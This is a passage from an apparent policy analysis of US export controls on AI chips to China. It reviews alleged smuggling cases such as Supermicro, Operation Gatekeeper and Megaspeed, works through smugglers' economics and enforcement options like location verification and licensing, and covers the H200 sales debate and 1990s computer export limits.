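Rents changed as the model predicts. Customers who could not buy servers turned to renting inside China, where B300 rents rose by almost 10 per cent from mid-November. In the United States, B300 rents fell by about 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. The rule may have contributed to both changes, because Asian data centres that could no longer serve large Chinese customers began offering spare capacity to American ones.

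The rule also put hardware on the market that smugglers might buy. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that sellers had offered thousands of B300s since BIS announced the rule. Other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. If 2,000 of them reached China, they would fill 250 servers, worth $750 million at the early December price. Getting them there may be difficult, however, because Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries at about the same time, which makes it harder to hide diverted servers among ordinary deliveries.

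Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, some of the largest potential customers, have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. Because Huawei's output is limited, this shift will probably lengthen the wait for its Ascend chips and leave smaller companies with fewer alternatives to the black market.

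## Diversion cases and the enforcement measures they support

Black-market prices rose sharply after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026, which suggests that enforcement can raise a smuggler's costs. Court records show how much equipment smugglers allegedly moved before anyone stopped them, and which checks failed. A guilty plea is stronger evidence than an indictment because the defendant admits the offence, but most of the largest claims about chip smuggling are still only accusations.

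### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors charged the co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

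The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no total for what reached China over the whole scheme. At the scheme's average of about $31,000 a chip, $510 million comes to about 16,000 chips.

Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to deceive inspectors. Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China. In December 2025, a camera recorded Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection.

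Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun must testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a replacement indictment that added a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Justice Department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

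In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China. At April 2026 prices, those 74 servers would have sold in China for about $33 million more than they cost in the United States.

### Operation Gatekeeper and other cases

Prosecutors have firmer proof in Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that sent H100s and H200s to China. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that the American businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling chips worth at least $160 million. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. The network stored chips in American warehouses, relabelled them with an invented brand and used buyers who hid the real customer. In December 2025, prosecutors charged two more businessmen,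 Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, and allege that Yuan helped arrange sham inspections.

The Justice Department announced the operation on the day President Trump said the United States would allow H200 sales to China. A later licence for other buyers does not make the earlier shipments legal, but a jury may find it harder to see the harm in smuggling a chip that the government now licenses for sale.

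Prosecutors in Florida allege that two men used a fake property company to send 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and one involving 50 H200s.

In another case, a supplier's compliance checks stopped the orders. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, and that 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The supplier blocked the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Authorities arrested Zheng in March 2026, and the other two surrendered a few days later.

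By mid-November 2026, the government had charged 17 people in six investigations since the start of the second Trump administration, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The five cases that EconoTimes reviewed included guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

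Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. It is still disputed whether any of it reached China. Nvidia once could not find about 50,000 of the chips but now says it has identified substantially all of them.

Prosecutors made their case more specific on 8 December 2026, when they alleged that Shao had paid for servers on Megaspeed's behalf, used other companies to hide the real buyer, and helped arrange shipment to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the diversion as partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026) reports that Shao owns a company that makes parts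 for Chinese missile and radar systems. The new indictment charges Shao, Liaw and Chang, but not Megaspeed. Shao's alleged purchases could explain how chips reached China without appearing in Megaspeed's warehouses.

Five days before the new charges, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. His concession is credible because Nvidia had good reason to deny smuggling, but he did not say how many chips were involved.

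Huang told senators that Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating. He said that data centres often keep new servers in boxes for weeks or months, and that Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

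Nvidia stopped those sales in June 2025. The Commerce Department had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter, the formal notice by which BIS tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Gioino (2026), in *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*, reports that the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, has asked the department for a list of all such letters since January 2025. If BIS strongly suspected Megaspeed of smuggling in 2024 and did not tell Nvidia, Nvidia could have kept selling to it without knowing of those suspicions.

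### Purchases by Chinese universities

Restricted chips also reach Chinese buyers a few at a time. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes how universities and research institutes obtained 56 chips found in procurement records. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. One state research institute bought four A100s for what the contract called a communications management platform.

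The 56 chips cost about 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or around $30,000 each. The records show who bought the chips, but not when or how they entered China. An A100 could have come from stock that a dealer imported legally before October 2022. The purchases are hard for American officials to prevent because a reseller inside China can supply four chips without contacting anyone abroad.

### What the cases have in common

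In the large cases, the chips were sold to an intermediary between the manufacturer and the Chinese user. The intermediary was in some cases a shell company and in others a company that could plausibly claim to need thousands of chips. The seller saw a buyer in Texas, Thailand or Singapore. Most of the alleged routes passed through a country where the buyer did not need a licence at the time, so a shipment could leave the United States with papers that looked valid.

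Checks after the sale were weak because inspectors counted boxes or servers and had no independent way to confirm that the chips inside were the ones the manufacturer had sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of technical ways to monitor chips, identifies this as a general flaw in export controls, which assume that officials can verify who uses a chip after the sale but do not provide a way to do it.

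The time between an alleged scheme and the first charges has been long.

| Case | Early date | First known check or refusal | First charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Scheme allegedly began around October 2023 | Company audit, August 2025 | March 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Alleged partnership began in May 2023 | Seller blocked order after October 2023 | March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Commerce inquiry opened in 2024 | Site check, June 2025 | December 2026, against Shao |

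In the Supermicro case, the first charges came about 29 months after the scheme allegedly began. The audit came three months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly left for China. Investigators may have known about the scheme well before they charged anyone, and may have delayed an arrest to identify more people, but a late arrest cannot recover chips that are already running in a Chinese data centre.

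These cases are not a random sample of smuggling, because they include schemes that left behind group chats, camera footage or suspicious orders, and more careful smugglers may use other methods. The cases are therefore better evidence of which checks can fail than of how most smuggled chips travel.

### What a smuggler stands to lose

Forfeiture and the speed of detection can matter more to a smuggler's expected profit than the length of a prison sentence. Suppose a smuggler sends 100 servers, each with eight B300s, to China at the prices of April 2026:

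- The servers cost $550,000 each and sell for $1 million, a difference of $45 million in total.
- Handling costs $3,000 a chip, or $2.4 million, which leaves $42.6 million.
- If the smuggler is caught, the government takes the full $100 million of sales revenue.
- The smuggler also expects five years in prison and would pay $2 million a year to avoid it, which adds $10 million to the loss.

The gain is $42.6 million and the loss on capture is $110 million, so the smuggler breaks even when the chance of capture is 42.6 ÷ 110, or 39 per cent. In late 2025, a server cost $500,000 in the United States and $570,000 in China. At those prices, the gain after handling was only $4.6 million and the loss on capture was $67 million, so the break-even chance of capture was about 7 per cent.

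| Chance of capture | Expected profit, late 2025 prices | Expected profit, April 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.3 million | $37.1 million |
| 25% | –$12.2 million | $15.1 million |
| 50% | –$28.9 million | –$12.4 million |

The export conspiracy charge in the Supermicro case carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two original charges carry up to five years each. Judges rarely impose the maximum on every count, but if the smuggler expected the full 30 years, the cost of prison would rise to $60 million and the break-even chance at April prices would fall from 39 to 27 per cent.

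Now suppose investigators arrive a year late and recover only a tenth of the revenue. With the five-year sentence, the loss on capture falls to $20 million, so the smuggler would come out ahead even if capture were certain. This result depends on the dollar value assumed for prison time, and many people would not accept five years in prison for any amount of money. The example still shows why it matters that prosecutors can seize money and goods quickly.

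The chance of capture is also lower than the chance of detection, because investigators cannot always reach the people responsible. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect 25 per cent of smuggling. If half of the detected smugglers escape capture, the chance of capture is 12.5 per cent, and the expected profit at April prices is about $29 million. However, the risk grows with repeated shipments. If the chance of capture is 5 per cent on each shipment, the chance of at least one capture in 20 shipments is 64 per cent.

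### Licences for five more countries

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no link to China. The Commerce Department judged that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Sales to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report them (Morrison Foerster).

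Previously, a smuggler with a front company in Malaysia only had to deceive the seller. Now the smuggler must also persuade BIS before the chips leave, which makes a convincing front company harder to set up and gives officials a chance to keep the chips out of China. The cases support the choice of region. Megaspeed is in Singapore, the main buyer in the Supermicro case was in Southeast Asia, and EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which exporters named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination because exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time.

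Smugglers can reroute shipments through other countries. C4ADS found shipments that passed through India and Vietnam as well as Malaysia, and the new rule does not add India. Changing routes takes time, though, and a new company that orders thousands of chips should attract more attention in a country with few data centres. It would stand out less in India, which has a large data-centre industry.

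The exemption for American buyers could become another weak point, since Operation Gatekeeper involved companies in Texas, Virginia and New York. But American prosecutors can search those companies and arrest their owners, which they could not easily do in Malaysia. The required reports would also give BIS a list of buyers to check, though it may not have enough staff to check them.

### Checks on customers and resale

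Customer checks raise smugglers' costs at the point where doing so costs everyone else the least, because a seller can refuse a suspicious order before any chip moves. The $170 million order that a supplier blocked shows that such checks can work. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues for stronger ones in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026). He points out that American law is designed to stop chips from leaving the country, not to stop Chinese firms from buying them inside it. Stricter duties on sellers would make it harder to stockpile chips in an American warehouse.

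Huang responds that the supply chain is too complicated to follow. Nvidia sells to server makers, who sell to cloud companies and others, so smuggling happens at "our customers' customers' customer". He describes the problem fairly, but Nvidia could still inspect Megaspeed's sites and cut off sales once it grew suspicious. A manufacturer could require its largest indirect customers to agree to inspections before they receive any chips.

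Sellers also lose revenue when they refuse customers, and their own staff may help a smuggler. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder and a general manager of deceiving the company's compliance team. Penalties on companies can reduce the incentive to make illegal sales. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China. If a seller keeps half the sale price as profit, a penalty of twice the sale price outweighs that profit once the chance of paying it exceeds 25 per cent. The chance may be that high for a well-known public company, but a shell company with no assets can close to avoid paying.

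Ansari considers customer checks by cloud providers achievable in the near term, but warns that a customer can split its work among several providers. Chip buyers can likewise split their orders among several sellers. Sellers would therefore need to report large orders to BIS, which could add up each buyer's total.

Requiring owners to notify BIS when they resell chips would extend these checks beyond the first sale. BIS would have a record of each chip's current owner, and an inspector could compare the serial numbers in a warehouse with that record. A company that had secretly sold its servers would have to lie about them, and prosecutors may find the lie easier to prove than where the servers ended up.

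Smugglers would not report their own sales, and the alleged sticker-swapping suggests that serial numbers on a box are unreliable. The reporting duty would help mainly by getting honest resellers to report, which would leave fewer chips with unknown owners for inspectors to concentrate on. It would work better if each chip's identity could also be verified electronically. BIS would need to exempt small sales of old chips to keep the paperwork manageable, but then the Chinese institute's purchase of four A100s might escape notice.

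### Checking where chips are

Location verification would shorten the time between diversion and discovery. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

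In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says the latest AI chips already have the functions this needs. Burga proposes regular checks, for example once a month. In the Supermicro case, replica servers could not have replied to a check. A monthly check might have exposed the missing chips by June 2025, two months before the company's audit, if the buyer had been required to connect the chips.

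A smuggler can defeat the check by keeping the chips offline. Burga replies that BIS could concentrate its inspections on chips that stop responding. Huang's testimony suggests that this would also flag honest data centres, which leave servers in boxes for weeks or months. BIS could set a deadline for the first response and inspect any servers that miss it, but it would have to investigate some false alarms.

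Faking a location is harder because the smuggler would need to extract the secret key from each chip and answer from a computer in the right place. Burga thinks only a government might manage this for thousands of chips. Ansari argues that hardware checks do not need to be impossible to defeat as long as tampering leaves evidence. The method also locates a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles, so it may not distinguish northern Vietnam from southern China.

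Privacy is a weaker objection, because the location check reveals only roughly where a chip is, not what it is doing. The check is also much easier to introduce than hardware that limits what a chip can compute. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to put it into enough chips.

The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, had not become law by early December 2026. The Korea Times reported on 3 December that the bill had support from both parties. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

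### Rewards for insiders

Large smuggling schemes need accomplices, any of whom could report them. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case describe a scheme involving company executives, brokers and a shipping firm, and Sun's agreement to testify shows how useful an insider can be. Sun agreed only after an arrest, but a reward could bring an insider forward while the chips are still in a warehouse.

If the government paid an informant 10 per cent of the $100 million it recovered in the earlier example, the reward would be $10 million. Matching that for each of four accomplices would cost the smuggler $40 million of the $42.6 million gain. Most accomplices would accept less because reporting also carries risks, but the reward would still make their help more expensive.

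If rewards are paid from recovered money, there may be little to pay out when the chips are in China and the organisers are fugitives. The government could instead pay rewards from a general fund of export penalties, so that a single fine like the one against Applied Materials would cover many of them. False tips would also take up investigators' time, although BIS could ask for shipping records or serial numbers before opening an inquiry. The evidence that rewards would help against chip smuggling is still indirect, because it comes from how the schemes worked rather than from a trial of rewards.

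### Staff and money at BIS

The alleged shipments of April and May 2025 averaged about $170 million a week. Federal spending on enforcing export controls was $122 million in all of 2025, according to Burnham, and that also covered many other technologies and countries. Inspectors, analysts and officers abroad directly raise the chance of catching smugglers. Every other measure depends on them too, because someone has to review the licences and inspect in person any chips that stop responding.

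Congress has approved an extra $44 million for BIS, with posts for officers in Taiwan and Finland, and the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027. Gerut reports that the 2027 request would double the workforce devoted to export controls. Even a small effect on smuggling could justify the cost. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. If the extra $44 million kept out just 1 per cent of that number, it would cost about $9,200 per H100-equivalent, less than a third of the price of an H100.

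A larger budget will not produce quick results. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles export cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years to develop. A lack of money was also not obviously the main problem in the Megaspeed case, since BIS had been investigating the company for months before it asked Nvidia for sales records. BIS can send a seller a warning letter long before prosecutors have enough evidence for a trial, so Congress could pair a larger budget with deadlines for deciding whether to send one.

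### Why allowances for each firm are easy to split

An exemption that gives each company its own quota rewards smugglers for creating more companies. Under such an exemption in the repealed AI Diffusion Rule, each firm in many countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s worth $42.5 million, with no limit for the country as a whole.

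Burga noted that a smuggler could register a shell company online for a few thousand dollars, and proposed cutting the allowance to about 200 H100s in countries with a higher risk of diversion. Firms there could still receive 1,700 if the chips had approved security features such as location verification. The table shows how the cut would affect a smuggler who wants 50,000 H100s a year, assuming each company costs $5,000 to register.

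| Yearly allowance per firm | Companies needed | Registration cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 H100s | 30 | $3 |
| 200 H100s | 250 | $25 |

Registering a shell company costs almost nothing per chip under either allowance, but a convincing one costs more because it needs an address, staff and a reason to buy AI servers. Grunewald and Aird's estimates imply that a shell company buying 100 chips costs roughly $480,000 a year. If most of that cost is fixed, it would come to about $280 per chip under the larger allowance and $2,400 under the smaller one, which is nearly 10 per cent of the price of a $25,000 chip.

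The lower allowance would also create more chances for discovery. If each company had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing the network, the chance of exposure would be about 45 per cent with 30 companies and over 99 per cent with 250. The real difference would be smaller, because companies that use the same forged documents tend to pass or fail checks together.

A lower allowance would place some of the burden on honest small buyers, since a start-up that wanted 500 chips without the security features would have to apply for a licence. BIS could reduce that burden by keeping the allowance higher and counting all companies with the same owner as one buyer, much as it adds up linked data centres under the remote-access limit. This works only if officials can identify the owners. C4ADS needed corporate records to trace Megaspeed's owners, and still described the structure as opaque.

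## Where to set the threshold and how to adjust it

A higher threshold can make smuggling less profitable, but only by letting Chinese companies buy better chips legally. The computing capacity that China imports each year has two parts:

imported capacity = legal sales + smuggled chips

Raising the threshold leaves China with less capacity only if smuggling falls by more than legal sales rise.

### The break-even point

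Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. If licensed H200s ended all smuggling, China would import less computing power than before only if it bought fewer than 480,000 of them a year.

Legal sales are unlikely to displace all smuggling, so the break-even is usually lower:

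break-even legal sales = smuggled capacity × share of it that legal sales displace

The table applies this to Epoch AI's median and to both ends of its 90 per cent interval, in H100-equivalents a year.

| Share of smuggling displaced | If smugglers bring in 189,000 | If 480,000 | If 1,289,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47,000 | 120,000 | 322,000 |
| 50% | 95,000 | 240,000 | 645,000 |
| 100% | 189,000 | 480,000 | 1,289,000 |

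The types of chip that smugglers carry give a rough idea of the share. If half of the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, with about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, they supplied about 320,000 H100-equivalents and older chips supplied the other 160,000. Buyers of smuggled H100s and H200s have an obvious reason to switch to a licensed H200, but buyers of Blackwells have much less reason. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same 8-bit speed, whereas in late 2025 smugglers charged only about 14 per cent above the American price for B300 servers. If licensed H200s had displaced only the older chips, the break-even would have been about 160,000 a year.

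Licensed chips are also more useful than smuggled ones of the same model, because Nvidia can service them and a buyer can openly build a large cluster with them. This lowers the break-even point further.

Actual sales in 2026 were small. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, and Chinese restrictions kept the company from selling all the H200s it had licences for. The roughly 40,000 that reached the mainland by November added little to China's capacity and could not have displaced much smuggling.

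### What the January 2026 cap allows

The January 2026 rule limits exports of each chip to half of its American sales. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimates those sales at around 2 million H200s and probably another 2 million H100s, so China could buy about 1 million of each. CNAS (2026) calculated a limit of almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. The total depends partly on whether companies export the H100. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), infers from the criteria for the 25 per cent fee that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X are likely to matter.

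All these limits are well above the yearly break-even of 480,000, but they apply to totals since each chip's launch. If China bought 1 million H200s evenly over two years, it would get 500,000 a year, close to the break-even for a policy that ended all smuggling. If it bought them all in one year, legal sales alone would be twice the median estimate of smuggling. The rule does not limit how quickly China can buy the chips. A yearly limit would let BIS keep legal sales below its estimate of the smuggling they displace.

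The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the number of chips exported matters more than the decision to allow them, because a few hundred thousand H200-class chips would have a very different effect from several million. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million in a year without export limits.

### How exports change the American lead

The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing capacity produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut this to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, according to the study's summary, but the detailed results give ranges of 4.0 to 1.3 times and 6.7 to 2.1 times. The higher range seems to apply if American developers make full use of the Blackwell chips' 4-bit speed, which H200s and Huawei's chips lack.

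The bottom of each range depends on how much China would spend. The study assumes that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as on the stronger B30A, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies. It also includes some smuggled Blackwells in the scenarios with H200 exports but none in the 21-to-49 baseline. The comparison overstates what a ban achieves, because chips would still be smuggled under a ban.

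A rough calculation that adds smuggling back in compares China's new supply with what Nvidia has left for the rest of the world. It uses Epoch AI's 2026 production estimates of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. It leaves out other chip designers and assumes that smuggling continues at its 2025 pace unless H200s displace it.

| Scenario | China's new supply | Nvidia's supply to everyone else | Ratio |
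|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0.88 million | 23.0 million | 26 |
| Ban, with smuggling | 1.36 million | 22.5 million | 17 |
| 1 million H200s, no smuggling | 1.88 million | 22.0 million | 12 |
| 1 million H200s, Blackwell smuggling continues | 2.20 million | 21.7 million | 10 |

Smuggling reduces the lead considerably, but selling 1 million H200s in one year would reduce it further, even if the sales ended smuggling altogether.

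McGuire gives a larger estimate of the effect of sales. He calculates that 1 million H200s would increase the capacity China installs in 2026 by 250 per cent compared with relying on domestic chips alone. That implies domestic output of about 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. Adding 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to McGuire's baseline cuts the increase to about 114 per cent, or 59 per cent if the legal chips replace all the smuggled ones. Most of the disagreement over how much H200 sales would matter comes from different estimates of Huawei's output and the amount of smuggling, which nobody outside China knows well.

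A lead in total computing capacity is valuable because it can grow. The Carnegie Endowment points out that companies with more chips can build better products, earn more and buy more chips. It adds that OpenAI used most of its 2024 computing capacity for research, so a country's capacity affects how many new ideas its developers can test as well as how large a model they can train.

### The dispute over selling H200s

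Huang argues for licensed sales on the grounds that a ban protects Huawei. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he compared AI chips with 5G mobile networks and warned against a policy that would "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to write their software for Huawei's chips. Huawei then earns money to improve those chips and can later sell them abroad. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) adds that Beijing wants its companies to buy domestic chips even when they are worse, so the American ban helped Beijing achieve that goal.

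This argument is weaker because Huawei's chips sold out in 2026, when shortages of factory capacity and memory limited its output. An H200 sold to a company already waiting for Huawei's Ascend chips adds to China's computing capacity without taking a sale from Huawei. The Institute for Progress also expects Beijing to use procurement rules to maintain demand for domestic chips whatever Washington does. This is largely what happened, as China held back most of the H200s that the United States had licensed.

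Huang's point about software is harder to dismiss. The Institute for Progress concedes that a complete ban might push China's best developers to use Huawei's chips, and that they would improve Huawei's software faster than less expert users could. But it notes that the Chinese government had already pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips when DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips. Better software would also be of limited use while Huawei could not make enough chips.

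The debate inside China suggests that no one can count on steady chip sales there. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes one camp that wants to buy the most advanced chips available so that Chinese AI does not fall further behind, and another that puts independence from American suppliers first. If Beijing's policy shifts between the two, a threshold that Washington sets in response to smuggling may have little effect one year and a large effect the next.

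McGuire calls the January rule "strategically incoherent" and argues that its conditions would block most or all sales if BIS applied them strictly. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, but high-bandwidth memory is scarce and every chip made for China uses some. They must also certify that buyers will keep the Chinese military from using the chips, but the most likely buyers include Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. If BIS instead accepts the certificates at face value, it has few ways to prove any of them false. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also describes the conditions as difficult to audit and enforce.

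McGuire is most worried about the precedent. If the same formula, half of American sales, were applied to Nvidia's GB300 a year later, China could buy 2.5 million of them. McGuire estimates that this would raise the capacity China installs in 2027 by more than 1,000 per cent compared with relying on domestic chips.

McGuire would instead deny China all AI chips. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, also opposes selling it powerful chips, and Anthropic has called for stronger action against smuggling. A complete ban would be simpler to administer, because every restricted chip found in China would be suspect, but it would also leave smugglers with more customers. To succeed, it would have to stop shipments through third countries, which are no easier for the United States to verify than a Chinese buyer's promises. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell chips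 to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

The weight these arguments deserve depends partly on how soon AI might greatly surpass people. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* draws on an article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who ask whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If it accelerates, a lead of a year or two in computing capacity could decide who reaches superintelligence first, and rivals might not catch up quickly. If it levels off, keeping customers around the world on American technology becomes more valuable.

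### A fee or a ban

Economists usually prefer a fee to a ban because a fee gives the government some of the extra money buyers are willing to pay, which would otherwise go to smugglers. At $30,000 each, a 25 per cent fee on 480,000 H200s would raise $3.6 billion, about 30 times what the federal government spent on enforcing export controls in 2025.

The cost of smuggling limits how high the fee can go. If buying through a shell company adds 25 per cent to the price of a chip, a fee of 40 per cent would send buyers back to the smugglers. Stricter enforcement makes smuggling more expensive, so it lets the government charge more. But a fee can do little about the main concern, which is how much computing capacity China gets, because a buyer who would pay two or three times the list price will not be put off by a 25 per cent fee.

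BIS therefore combined the fee with a quota. But a quota smaller than demand creates a shortage, which lets anyone who holds a chip charge more for it. In October, a Chinese university paid about $26,500 more for each H200 than a $30,000 chip would cost with the fee. The US government could collect much of that difference by auctioning the quota, although it would have to design the auction to comply with the constitutional ban on export taxes. Buyers who lost the auction would still want chips, so the incentive to smuggle would remain.

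Opponents of licensed sales also say that the sales give smugglers cover. An H200 in a Chinese data centre no longer proves that someone broke the law, and a company with a licence for 5,000 could hide another 1,000 among them. This risk is limited because most smugglers need to deceive people outside China. Licensed H200s have to pass through the United States for testing, so an H200 travelling from Malaysia to Shenzhen would still look suspicious. BIS could also record the identity of every licensed chip during testing, which would let an inspector with access to a Chinese data centre pick out the unlicensed ones. If BIS kept no such record, or inspectors couldn't get in, smuggled chips would be fairly well hidden among the licensed ones.

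### The computer limits of the 1990s

The United States faced a similar problem when it controlled exports of fast computers. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a peak rate adjusted for the length of the numbers, much like TPP. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the government kept raising the limit. The figures from 1996 onwards are for countries such as Russia and China.

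| Year | Speed above which an exporter generally needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 2000 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, then 20,000 and 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002, the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, or about 73 per cent a year, which is close to the long-run growth in the speed of Nvidia's best chips. The government raised the limit mainly because ordinary machines had caught up. When it announced the 1999 increase, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that widely available computers had "more than exceeded" the levels chosen in 1995. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, faster than many machines that had needed a licence eight years earlier.

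The 1996 limits drew on a Stanford University study that the government had commissioned. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that computer controls make sense only if three things are true: some important military work needs fast computers, countries of concern are able to do that work, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. From this they derived a range for the limit:

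what can no longer be controlled < limit < what sensitive uses need

They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. Below that speed, manufacturers had sold too many small, easily upgraded machines through too many dealers for anyone to keep track of them. They based the upper bound on the computing needs of American military work. A group of research and weapons-design tasks started at around 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, started at around 10,000.

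The range was narrowing quickly. The authors expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which was above the speed at which the first group of tasks began. They expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They recommended a review at least once a year because the government tended to delay reviews until industry pressure built up.

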